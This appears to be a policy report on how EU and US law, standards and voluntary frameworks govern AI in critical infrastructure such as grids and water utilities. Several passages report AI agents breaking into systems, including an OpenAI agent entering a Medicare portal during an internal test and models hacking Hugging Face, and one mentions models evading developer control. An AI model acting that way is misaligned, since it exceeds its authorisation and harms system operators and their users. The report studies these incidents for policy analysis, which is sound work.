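The load-balancing tool is in a listed sector and its operator is a designated one, so the tool is high-risk if it is a safety component. It is a safety component if it operates switches by itself and nothing else would prevent a bad decision from overheating a line, because its failure would then endanger people and property. If it only looks for the cheapest way to share the load, and separate relays disconnect an overloaded line whatever the tool does, its provider (the company that develops it or sells it under its own name) can argue that it only optimises and is not a safety component. The Commission tells assessors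 to take such backups into account. Making a person confirm each switching operation would not take the tool out of the high-risk category, because the classification depends on what the tool is for.

Recital 55, however, describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but that the infrastructure does not need in order to function, such as a fire alarm in a data centre. Read literally, this would perversely exclude a load-balancing tool if the grid could not run without it. The Omnibus wording on dangerous failures probably prevents that result, since an article of a law prevails over a recital, but the duties do not apply yet and no court has had to decide the question.

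The maintenance tool is clearly not high-risk as long as it only writes reports. It does not directly protect anything, and an engineer can check the original notes if a report is garbled. Its provider would not need the Article 6(3) exemption for listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as narrow procedural tasks. The classification could change if the company let the tool decide which transformers to inspect. The Commission's draft treats detecting a maintenance need as a safety function if neglecting that need could lead directly to physical harm. But the draft also excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines from the high-risk category, because the pipeline's other safety systems work independently of it.

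Some of the official examples are hard to reconcile. *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission web page that reproduces them, lists as high-risk an AI system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown. It lists as not high-risk a system that detects anomalies in grid data for a human operator to check. A system that forecasts grid imbalances at 15-minute intervals is also not high-risk, although the Commission accepts that its errors could affect grid stability. Providers describe a product's intended purpose themselves, so they have some freedom to present a borderline product as only advisory.

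### What the provider and the operator must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data to train and test it, document how it works and make sure it keeps logs. People must be able to oversee the system, and it must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. For the load-balancing tool, this would mean testing it on hard frosts as well as mild winters, telling the electricity company when the tool becomes unreliable, and protecting it against false sensor readings.

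The provider then certifies its own compliance. The Omnibus notes that, within Annex III, outside certifiers currently have a role only for biometric systems such as face recognition. Self-certification is cheaper and avoids a wait for the few people who understand both AI and power grids. However, an authority may not look at the load-balancing tool until after something has gone wrong.

The electricity company is a "deployer", meaning an organisation that uses the system in its work. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs for at least six months. If the company builds the tool itself, it has the provider's duties as well. When a high-risk system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the provider must tell the authorities within two days of learning of it. A large company that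 breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

National authorities will supervise AI systems used in critical infrastructure. The Omnibus gives the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, sole charge of many systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, except those in point 2. National officials are more likely than the AI Office to know the local grid, but they may know much less about the model.

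### Standards that came too late

The Act's requirements are general. An engineer who has to make a load-balancing tool "appropriately" accurate needs a test method and preferably a numerical target. The EU usually fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations made up of national standards bodies and committees, to write a standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks the text against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

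A harmonised standard is voluntary, unlike a NERC standard, which binds American power companies once FERC approves it. But a provider that doesn't follow the European standard has to work out and defend its own way of complying. A big manufacturer can pay for that, while a small software company may have little choice but to follow the standard.

According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission requested the AI standards in May 2023, before the Act was final, and amended the request in January 2025. A joint committee called JTC 21 drafts them. Smith reports that they were due by August 2025 but slipped to 2026.

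CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work that autumn. On 30 September 2025 their technical board put new projects outside the Commission's request on hold, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports. In October the board set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts and allowed a standard to skip its final vote if national members had approved it in the earlier public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the measure as exceptional and temporary. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned it could undermine consensus. Their concern was reasonable, because a standards body has little authority apart from the agreement of its experts, but companies also need a finished standard before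 they can build products to it.

The first of these standards, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a provider uses to ensure it complies with the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its use as a harmonised standard to 14 October, about 41 months after the Commission's request. NERC and FERC took 29 months from order to approval for the network-monitoring standard, which was already slow. EN 18286 also does not specify how accurate a load-balancing tool has to be, because other standards cover accuracy.

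### How far the standards caused the postponement

The Act's high-risk duties for infrastructure were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. It cites late standards first, but also late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. The Commission caused part of the delay. Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* points out that the Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk missed their deadline of 2 February 2026. They came out as a draft in May. Under the original start date, companies would have had less than three months to find out which of their systems the Commission thought were covered.

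The best evidence that the lack of standards was the main cause of the delay is the Commission's proposal of November 2025. Under that proposal, the duties would have started once the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III. The EU's Parliament and governments removed that condition but kept the date, so the duties will now apply whether or not the standards are ready, as Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* notes. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* also explains the delay by a wish to give companies standards, specifications and guidelines first, though a standards body has a reason to stress how much companies need standards.

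The original Act did not make the duties depend on standards, however. The Commission could write common specifications if the standards did not arrive, and companies could have shown compliance without either. Lawmakers also faced political pressure from more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, which in July 2025 publicly asked for a two-year pause. Late standards were probably the largest practical cause of the postponement, and they gave the companies' demand a justification that supporters of the Act could accept. But EU lawmakers could have let the duties start with incomplete guidance instead of postponing them.

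The later date also lets more products avoid the rules. Under the Omnibus, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties start may keep selling identical units and must comply only if it significantly changes the design. McCann FitzGerald notes that systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A tool launched in November 2027 and used by a private grid company could stay exempt for as long as the equipment lasts, which may be decades. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements.

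### The models underneath

The rules for general-purpose models put duties on developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the Omnibus did not change when they apply. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can designate other models as posing such risk. Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. A developer in California has these duties if it puts its model on the EU market.

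The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw one. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Cyber offence is one of four systemic risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess. It covers large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. The description mentions models that let less skilled people carry out attacks or that automate the search for vulnerabilities. AISI's cyber ranges measure much the same abilities.

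Under the Code, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model, and sends the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. For its most capable models, it must update the report at least every six months. These updates should reveal a gain in ability between launches, like the one AISI measured in Claude Mythos Preview, though attackers may have had months to use it by then.

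The Code's main weakness is that developers set their own limits. It sets no cyber test score above which a developer must hold a model back. The AI Office can object to a lenient limit, but it must then argue about acceptable risk with a company that knows the model far better. Some developers also haven't signed the whole Code. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that stay out still have the legal duties and must show compliance in some other way. Signing helps a company show compliance but, as the Omnibus points out, does not bring the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would.

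### Operators, attackers and the limits of product safety

Two directives from 2022 bind operators whether or not they use AI. NIS2, the cybersecurity directive, mostly covers medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. These organisations must manage the risks to their networks, through measures such as backups and checks on suppliers, and send a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. The most important operators can face fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The Critical Entities Resilience directive covers other dangers, such as sabotage and floods. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to designate critical operators, which must then assess their risks and prepare to keep services running or restore them. These designations determine which operators' AI systems can be high-risk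 under the AI Act. Directives take effect through national laws, and many governments missed the October 2024 deadline for passing them, so protection has been uneven.

None of this gives the EU much power over an attacker abroad. Suppose someone outside the EU downloads an open-weight model and uses it to break into a Polish water company. The attacker commits a crime but has no duty under the AI Act. The model's developer may have had to test it before release, if it was powerful enough and on the EU market, but no regulator can recall the copy on the attacker's computer. NIS2 does more for the water company because it requires measures such as backups, which help even if no European authority can identify the attacker.

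Supporters of the Act can fairly answer that its high-risk rules were never meant to stop attackers, just as car safety law requires working brakes but isn't meant to stop a criminal from driving into a crowd. The rules do cover attacks on high-risk AI systems themselves, which must be able to resist manipulation such as false data. This defence works less well for the rules on general-purpose models, because the Code of Practice explicitly covers people who use models to attack. Those rules should be judged partly by whether they make such attacks harder.

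OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal would be an awkward case under either set of rules. It was not a safety component, so the high-risk duties would not have applied. It was also running in an internal test, while the Act's duties on models mostly apply to models that a developer has put on the market, and it is unclear how far they extend to an unreleased version. If a similar agent broke into a European health portal, NIS2 might require the portal's operator to report the break-in, but only once the operator had noticed it.

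A more serious criticism concerns failures that involve no attacker, which product-safety law is supposed to prevent. For example, a demand-forecasting model trained only on mild winters could leave a grid short of power in a hard frost. The Commission puts demand forecasting outside the high-risk category because separate systems handle the core safety functions. Those systems may protect the transformers, but they can do so by cutting off customers, and losing heating in a frost endangers people's health. The forecasting model would probably fall outside NERC's cyber standards as well.

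## Voluntary standards and guidance for AI in infrastructure

Several voluntary documents cover AI failures that the binding rules miss, such as an inaccurate demand forecast during a hard frost. American operators can consult a framework from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), a more general one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), guidance from nine security agencies, and an industrial security standard begun in 2002. The law usually does not require operators to follow any of the four.

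### The Homeland Security framework

In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an AI Safety and Security Board. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) limited the board to giving advice and allowed it up to 35 members. Because the subject is sensitive, it also exempted the board from the law that normally requires federal advisory committees to meet in public. The board first met in May 2024. Biometric Update's *DHS releases framework for the use of AI in critical infrastructure* reports that members identified a lack of common approaches to deploying AI, flaws in physical security, and a reluctance to share information within industries. DHS published the resulting framework on 14 November 2024.

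The framework divides responsibility among five groups. The table combines summaries by the law firms Alston & Bird and Morrison Foerster with the account in Biometric Update.

| Group | Examples of what DHS recommends |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Scan systems for weaknesses or let customers do it; plan backups with customers; give customers a clear way to report suspicious activity |
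| AI developers | Look for dangerous capabilities, including autonomous activity and hacking; test reliability in unusual conditions; support independent assessment of high-risk models |
| Infrastructure operators | Keep people involved in decisions that could harm infrastructure; tell the public how they use AI; monitor AI systems and share the results |
| Civil society | Work with developers on practical standards; research ways to evaluate AI in infrastructure |
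| Government | Fund programmes for responsible AI; cooperate with other countries; never let AI use conflict with core government functions |

This guidance is broader than the American rules for power and pipelines because it also addresses the companies that train the models. But its recommendations are very open to interpretation. For example, operators should include "appropriate" human involvement in consequential decisions. A company using a tool to balance load on a grid could argue that this means having an engineer approve every switching operation, or only having one read a log at the end of the week.

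DHS made the framework voluntary because it had no general power over how companies build or use AI, and because its leadership preferred to avoid regulation for the time being. Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, presented the framework partly as a substitute for law. He said at the launch that wide adoption might help delay or prevent premature rules that could "suffocate our inventiveness", according to Government Technology's *DHS Issues Guidance on Adopting AI in Critical Infrastructure*. The framework was more open to legislation. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reports that it suggested agencies use law and regulation to advance AI standards, and quotes a passage on clarifying how companies report incidents.

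### What became of it

Mayorkas told reporters that the framework "will endure". All 23 board members supported it, and he expected them to put it into practice and persuade others to do the same. Sixty-seven days later, on 20 January 2025, the new administration removed the members of every DHS advisory committee, as The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order the same day. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) then abolished the board from 7 March. The same notice ended an older forum, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where companies and agencies could discuss infrastructure security in private.

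Mayorkas was right in the narrow sense that the DHS framework survived. In September 2025 CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, still listed it on its page of *Partner AI Publications*. But there is very little evidence that anyone adopted it. WaterISAC, which circulates security information to water utilities, passed it on within five days (WaterISAC's *DHS Unveils Framework for the Safe and Secure Deployment of AI* (2024)), but that shows only that utilities had the chance to read it. There appears to be no public count of companies that follow it. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do test their models for hacking ability, but both had committed to such tests in 2023, so the tests can't be credited to the framework.

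Endorsing the framework also committed board members to very little. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, praised it for highlighting model evaluation and security testing, which he called "key areas for continued analysis and discussion". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board, and in June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal. Nobody was responsible for deciding whether OpenAI had departed from the framework. The question is debatable, because the recommendation on dangerous capabilities concerns models deployed in high-risk contexts and this agent was in an internal test.

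The government's own preparation was also incomplete. Biden's order required the agencies responsible for each infrastructure sector to assess its AI risks by January 2024. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, reviewed all 17 assessments in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). None measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be, so none showed which risks deserved attention first. The agencies had only 90 days, and DHS's instructions did not fully cover the task. DHS agreed to fix the instructions. According to GAO, it then paused the wider infrastructure policy for a review that President Trump had ordered, and by February 2026 it expected to finish the fix on 31 March 2027, more than three years after the first assessments were due.

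### NIST's framework and its unfinished profile

NIST is part of the Commerce Department and has no power to punish anyone. Its AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is for any organisation that uses AI, including hospitals and banks. The framework's four functions are govern, map, measure and manage.

For the demand-forecasting model, governing would include naming the person who answers for the forecast. Mapping would mean recording which decisions depend on it, such as how many power stations to have ready. Engineers could measure the risk by running the model on the coldest days of the past 40 years and comparing its forecasts with actual demand. Managing the risk might mean switching to an older method whenever the temperature falls below the lowest in the training data. The order of work is sensible, but the operator has to supply all the specifics, including how large an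 error it can accept.

NIST has begun to fill in some of them. On 7 April 2026 it announced a version of the framework adapted for critical infrastructure, called a profile. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes what the profile should cover. One example is a plant-monitoring system whose operators watch for changes that take it outside its "verified regions of validity", which is a good technical description of the frost problem. Another is an optimisation system that degrades gracefully in bad conditions and alerts a supervisor. The profile should also help operators explain their requirements to suppliers, which could be its most practical use because a small utility could copy the wording into a tender.

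For now, though, operators have only a plan for a profile. In June 2026 NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still pointed to the concept note. NIST also announced there that it was revising the main framework, so the profile has to be adapted from a document that is still changing. NIST invites anyone to comment or join its working sessions. A large software supplier can easily send someone, but a utility with one IT employee probably can't.

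### Guidance for AI in operational technology

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most useful of these documents for an engineer. Nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote it, and it came out on 3 December. It covers problems that general AI frameworks tend to skip, such as old equipment without standard data formats and AI systems that respond too slowly for a control process. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run the plant by hand.

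The agencies distinguish between kinds of AI. Models that predict equipment failures from sensor readings are already used close to the machinery. Language models mostly belong on the business network, perhaps using data exported from the plant, and "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The agencies also advise operators to ask first whether an established technology would do the job.

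The agencies recommend designs that push data out of the OT network without giving the AI system persistent access to it. A supplier may want a permanent connection to collect readings, but an intruder who takes over the supplier's server could use that connection to reach the controls.

Suppose a water company wants to use a supplier's cloud model to predict pump failures. Its engineer could proceed as follows:

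1. She lists the readings the model needs, such as vibration, motor temperature and running hours. Network diagrams and control logic stay inside the plant, since the agencies consider them highly valuable to attackers.
2. She sets up a computer in the control network to copy those readings every few minutes to a staging server, which sits in a buffer zone between the plant and the office. The plant side starts every transfer.
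3. She blocks traffic in the other direction. A firewall can refuse connections that begin outside, which is cheap, but someone may later change its settings. A data diode is safer and costs more. It has a light transmitter on the plant side and only a receiver on the other, so no signal can physically return.
4. She gives the supplier's model access to the staging server and nothing else. Its advice appears on a screen, and a maintenance planner decides whether to send someone to the pump.
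5. She deletes the supplier's old remote-access account. Then she tries to reach a pump controller from the staging server, and checks that the attempt fails and leaves a record.

For a maintenance system like this one, the agencies also recommend logging all inputs and outputs and running a statistical check for odd predictions. If the model suddenly predicts that eight pumps will fail this week, the planner should see a warning before taking any of them out of service.

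The design can't carry commands back to the plant, so it doesn't suit an AI system that adjusts valves itself. For such systems, the agencies advise limiting active control unless a person is in the loop. An attacker who controls the model could still make it recommend shutting down a healthy pump, and a contractor's infected laptop would bypass the design. But the design lets the company pursue maintenance savings without creating a new way into its controls.

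CISA and its partners emphasise that every action under the guidance is voluntary. They also admit a gap in the standards it relies on, because existing international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

### An industrial standard older than the AI boom

Engineers have a detailed standard for securing industrial equipment in general. The International Society of Automation (ISA), a US professional society, and the Geneva-based International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) both sell it as the ISA/IEC 62443 series. The technical content of the two versions is identical, according to ISA's *Quick Start Guide*. Separate parts cover the operator's security programme, the design of whole systems, and how manufacturers develop components.

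Under the standard, an operator groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and controls every connection between them. The water company's one-way link would be one of those connections. The operator also chooses one of four security levels for each zone, based on the attacker it expects. Level 2 is meant to protect against an attacker with general skills and few resources, and level 3 against one who understands industrial control systems.

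AI makes that choice harder. If an unskilled attacker can get a skilled engineer's methods from a model, as Booz Allen's factory test suggests, a plant that reasonably chose level 2 ten years ago may need level 3 today, even if its equipment hasn't changed.

In a position paper on industrial AI, ISA (2025) says standards such as the 62443 series play a key role in making AI systems transparent, secure and reliable. ISA has a good case on security, but it seems to overstate the effect on transparency and reliability, since 62443, like NERC's cyber standards, does little to make a forecast correct.

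### How a standards committee decides

The IEC's members are national committees, one per country, made up of manufacturers, operators, test laboratories, officials and academics. They nominate experts to a working group, which writes the draft, and then comment and vote on it. Before the vote, the committee developing the standard tries to reach consensus, which means that no important group still firmly opposes a substantial point, though unanimity isn't necessary. An international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating countries that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it.

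A typical international standard takes about three years from proposal to publication. The 62443 series took much longer. ISA formed its committee in 2002. Thirteen years later, the part on zones had yet to go to the committee for approval (SA Instrumentation & Control's *ISA99 committee advances cybersecurity standards* (2015)), and the IEC published it in 2020. Revision can also be slow. The part on secure product development dates from 2018, and the British standards body published a European draft amendment to it in March 2026 (BSI's *BS EN IEC 62443-4-1:2018/AA Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2026)).

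Each country has an equal vote under the rules, but some companies can take part far more than others because employers generally pay for their experts' hours and travel. A manufacturer gains from a standard that suits its products, so it has a reason to send people for years. A small waterworks would have to send its only technician and do without them for a week.

### Expertise and reach without a sanction

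The main argument for leaving the details to the bodies that write voluntary standards and guidance is that they know the equipment. When the TSA set the details itself in its second pipeline directive, it had to rewrite the directive after a year. By contrast, the oil company BP and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the 2025 guidance on operational technology. In the guidance's worked example of a generator, an operator limits how much of the network's bandwidth the AI system's data may use, a detail that a legislature would be unlikely to think of.

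Countries can also adopt voluntary documents more easily than they can align their laws. Nine agencies in seven countries could publish the same advice on the same day because none of them had to change a statute. The IEC lists power, water, healthcare and transport among the fields that its 62443 standards serve, according to ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Building a Resilient World*. A manufacturer can build a controller to one standard and sell it in Ohio and Bavaria. A foreign developer may respond more to a buyer who insists on a standard than to a regulator without jurisdiction.

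Contracts can make voluntary standards and guidance binding. ISA describes a way to certify products and suppliers' development processes against 62443, so a buyer can require a certificate instead of inspecting the software. The OT guidance recommends contract terms that require the supplier to disclose AI features, report signs that the AI gives bad advice, and let the operator switch those features off.

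Insurance can work in a similar way. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer, alleging that it had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The manufacturer agreed to give up the policy. The case is weak evidence that insurers will enforce AI standards, which are harder to check than an ordinary login measure. Legislatures can add an incentive too. A Texas AI law, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or a comparable framework.

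Industry clearly influenced who took part, but its influence on the content of the guidance is much harder to judge. Lincoln Daily News' *US Homeland Security names AI safety, security advisory board* lists the heads of ten technology companies among the 22 original members of the DHS board. None of the 22 ran a water or electricity utility, which is odd for a board on critical infrastructure. Some of the guidance's wording looks like a concession, such as the recommendation that developers label AI-generated content where technically feasible and "commercially reasonable". But it also supports independent assessment of high-risk models, which developers might have been glad to leave out.

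Slowness is mainly a problem for formal standards. The DHS board went from its first meeting to a published framework in about six months because it didn't need the approval of national committees. But an advisory board can end just as quickly, and this one lasted less than a year. The 62443 series has stayed in use through several administrations, partly because its procedure is slow. AI security probably needs both quick guidance for new attacks and slower standards for equipment that will stay in place for 20 years.

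Neither voluntary standards nor guidance carries a penalty of its own, and utilities' weak response to NERC's advice on data-centre loads is discouraging. Contracts and insurance make up for the missing penalty only where the buyer has some bargaining power. A national power company can refuse to buy from a supplier that doesn't include a switch to turn off the AI features. A town with 1,000 water customers will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms, unless it can buy jointly with other towns.

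## Rules and voluntary agreements for the developers of frontier models

When a small utility can't get a supplier to change a product, a government might succeed by going to the developer of the AI model inside it, since only a few companies train frontier models. In 2026 the US federal government tried this through two voluntary arrangements, set out in an executive order in June and an accord with six companies in September. California and New York have passed binding laws, but these cover fewer attacks on infrastructure than one might expect.

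### The June 2026 order

The main federal measure, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) describes it as a response to models such as Claude Mythos Preview. Trump gave agencies 60 days to set up the following process:

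1. Government experts build classified benchmarks, meaning secret tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs electronic espionage and protects classified networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets that threshold.
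3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. One purpose of their early access is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, and the order sets no minimum time between that release and the public one. A power company chosen as a partner might therefore have months to search its own systems with the new model, or only a few days.

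Trump also told CISA to make tools, including covered models "where appropriate", available to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This could help a utility with one IT employee, but if a model found 200 weaknesses, that employee would still have to fix them.

Another provision asks prosecutors to prioritize computer intrusions that involve AI, including the use of agents to access data unlawfully. It relies on existing criminal law, so a prosecutor would still face the question of intent that Australia faced after OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal.

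The order rules out using its frontier-model section to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security's analysis, Trump could not lawfully have created one without a statute, and courts would have blocked an attempt. If so, the disclaimer gave up little legal power, though it made clear to companies that they could decline.

### Who judges a model

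The Treasury, the NSA and CISA lead the work. Banks had warned that an AI-assisted attack could stop them from sending money, and Mueller (2026), in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*, reports that this fear helped to draw in the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, through the director of NIST. NIST contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has had testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The order doesn't mention CAISI. CAISI's staff can still advise through NIST, but the NSA's director decides which models are covered.

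The NSA is well suited to this job because it knows how real intrusions work and can compare a model's methods with undisclosed attacks. Keeping the tests secret also stops developers from training a model to do well or badly on them, but it means outside researchers can't check whether the threshold makes sense. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill called the FRONTIER Act, wants AI oversight to sit "in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned", according to Nolan (2026).

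The order also gives no named role to the Energy Department, the energy regulator FERC or the EPA. Experts on transformers and pumps may be consulted, but the order doesn't require it. A benchmark built only on office networks could miss a model that is unusually good at attacking industrial controls, and the public cannot tell whether the NSA's benchmark has this flaw.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump was about to sign a nearly identical order in late May, but the White House abruptly postponed the signing after inviting AI executives to the ceremony (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* also reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory.

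David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the shorter period "a game changer". He argued that companies could now fit the government's review into their other preparations without delaying a launch.

The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more to operators than to developers. Suppose government engineers testing a new model during the 30 days find a flaw in software that runs electrical substations, and the manufacturer writes a patch. Even if the patch came out on the first day, NERC's two 35-day limits on patching would allow some substations to still be without it on day 70. A 90-day period would have been long enough if the manufacturer needed no more than 20 days to write the patch. With 30 days, the operator's time to patch depends on how long the trusted partners have the model before everyone else.

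Sacks also said that the review would apply only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities" and not to each new version of a model. That would spare companies much needless paperwork. But a review limited to big launches could miss a gain between them, like the one AISI measured in Mythos Preview.

### A framework that nobody outside can read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials showed it to company staff the next day but did not let them scan or photograph it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October.

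Most of what the public knows about the framework comes from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios, for *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define either term. During the review, the model would be in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several agencies would take part, with no single office in charge. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their finished form.

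Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reports that the framework has no process for telling the public about incidents a model causes before release. This is a serious omission. OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic later disclosed three break-ins by its models, according to Fortune (2026). The Medicare agent was likewise running in an internal test. Access controls during the government's 30 days might prevent a few such incidents, but developers run agents for many months before that.

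It is debatable how voluntary the process is. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and released it widely only after officials agreed in July. Two weeks before the limited release, the Commerce Department had used export controls against two Anthropic models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concludes that Trump has built a licensing system without asking Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same view in June.

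The Anthropic case probably did put pressure on OpenAI. But there is no public evidence of an explicit threat, and a company may have its own reasons to let defenders see a dangerous model first. The Center for American Progress worries most that a president could use such a system to favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. The choice of trusted partners carries the same danger for infrastructure, and a utility left off the list would have no published criteria to appeal to.

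### The clearinghouse for software flaws

The vulnerability clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, is the part of the order that benefits operators most directly. The White House announced it on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War run it together.

Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse meant to handle reports of software flaws, which AI has made much harder to manage. Tom's Hardware reports that Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. If ten companies scan the same open-source software with such a model, its volunteer maintainer may receive ten reports of one flaw and several false reports. According to an official cited in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), the clearinghouse would avoid duplicate scanning and confirm which flaws are genuine. Engineers from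 government and industry would then rank the flaws and work on fixes.

The White House (2026) said at the launch that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and prioritise flaws, but gave no figures and did not name the participating companies. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises overblown, but saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first. That seems fair. Flaws are becoming easier to find, but the people who repair them still have limited time, so a trustworthy ranking would be useful even if Gold Eagle did nothing else.

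Legal protection is important because participation is voluntary. A utility that reports a weakness doesn't want the report used against it in a lawsuit. National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* warned in July that the main protections, which come from a 2015 law, would expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. It also predicted an early focus on banks because of the Treasury's role.

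### What California and New York require

California came close to regulating this kind of infrastructure risk directly in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", be able to shut a model down, and pay for an outside audit every year. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it selected models by size and cost, whether or not they were used in high-risk environments.

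That objection supports rules like the high-risk part of the EU AI Act, which depend on where a company uses AI. But a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. He probably accepted this bill largely because, unlike the first, it has no shutdown duty or compulsory audit.

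New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 1 January 2027, differed more from California's law until Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments with the legislature that brought it close to California's.

| | Harm that counts | Does the definition name infrastructure? | Reports and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Includes mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | Yes | Incidents within 72 hours; yearly outside audit |
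| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | No | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; no compulsory audit |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Close to SB 53 | No | Incidents within 72 hours; no compulsory audit |

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. They must also send California's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York has higher maximum penalties for repeated violations and a new office within its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

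Under SB 53, an attack on infrastructure counts as a catastrophic risk only if it is large enough and involves a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

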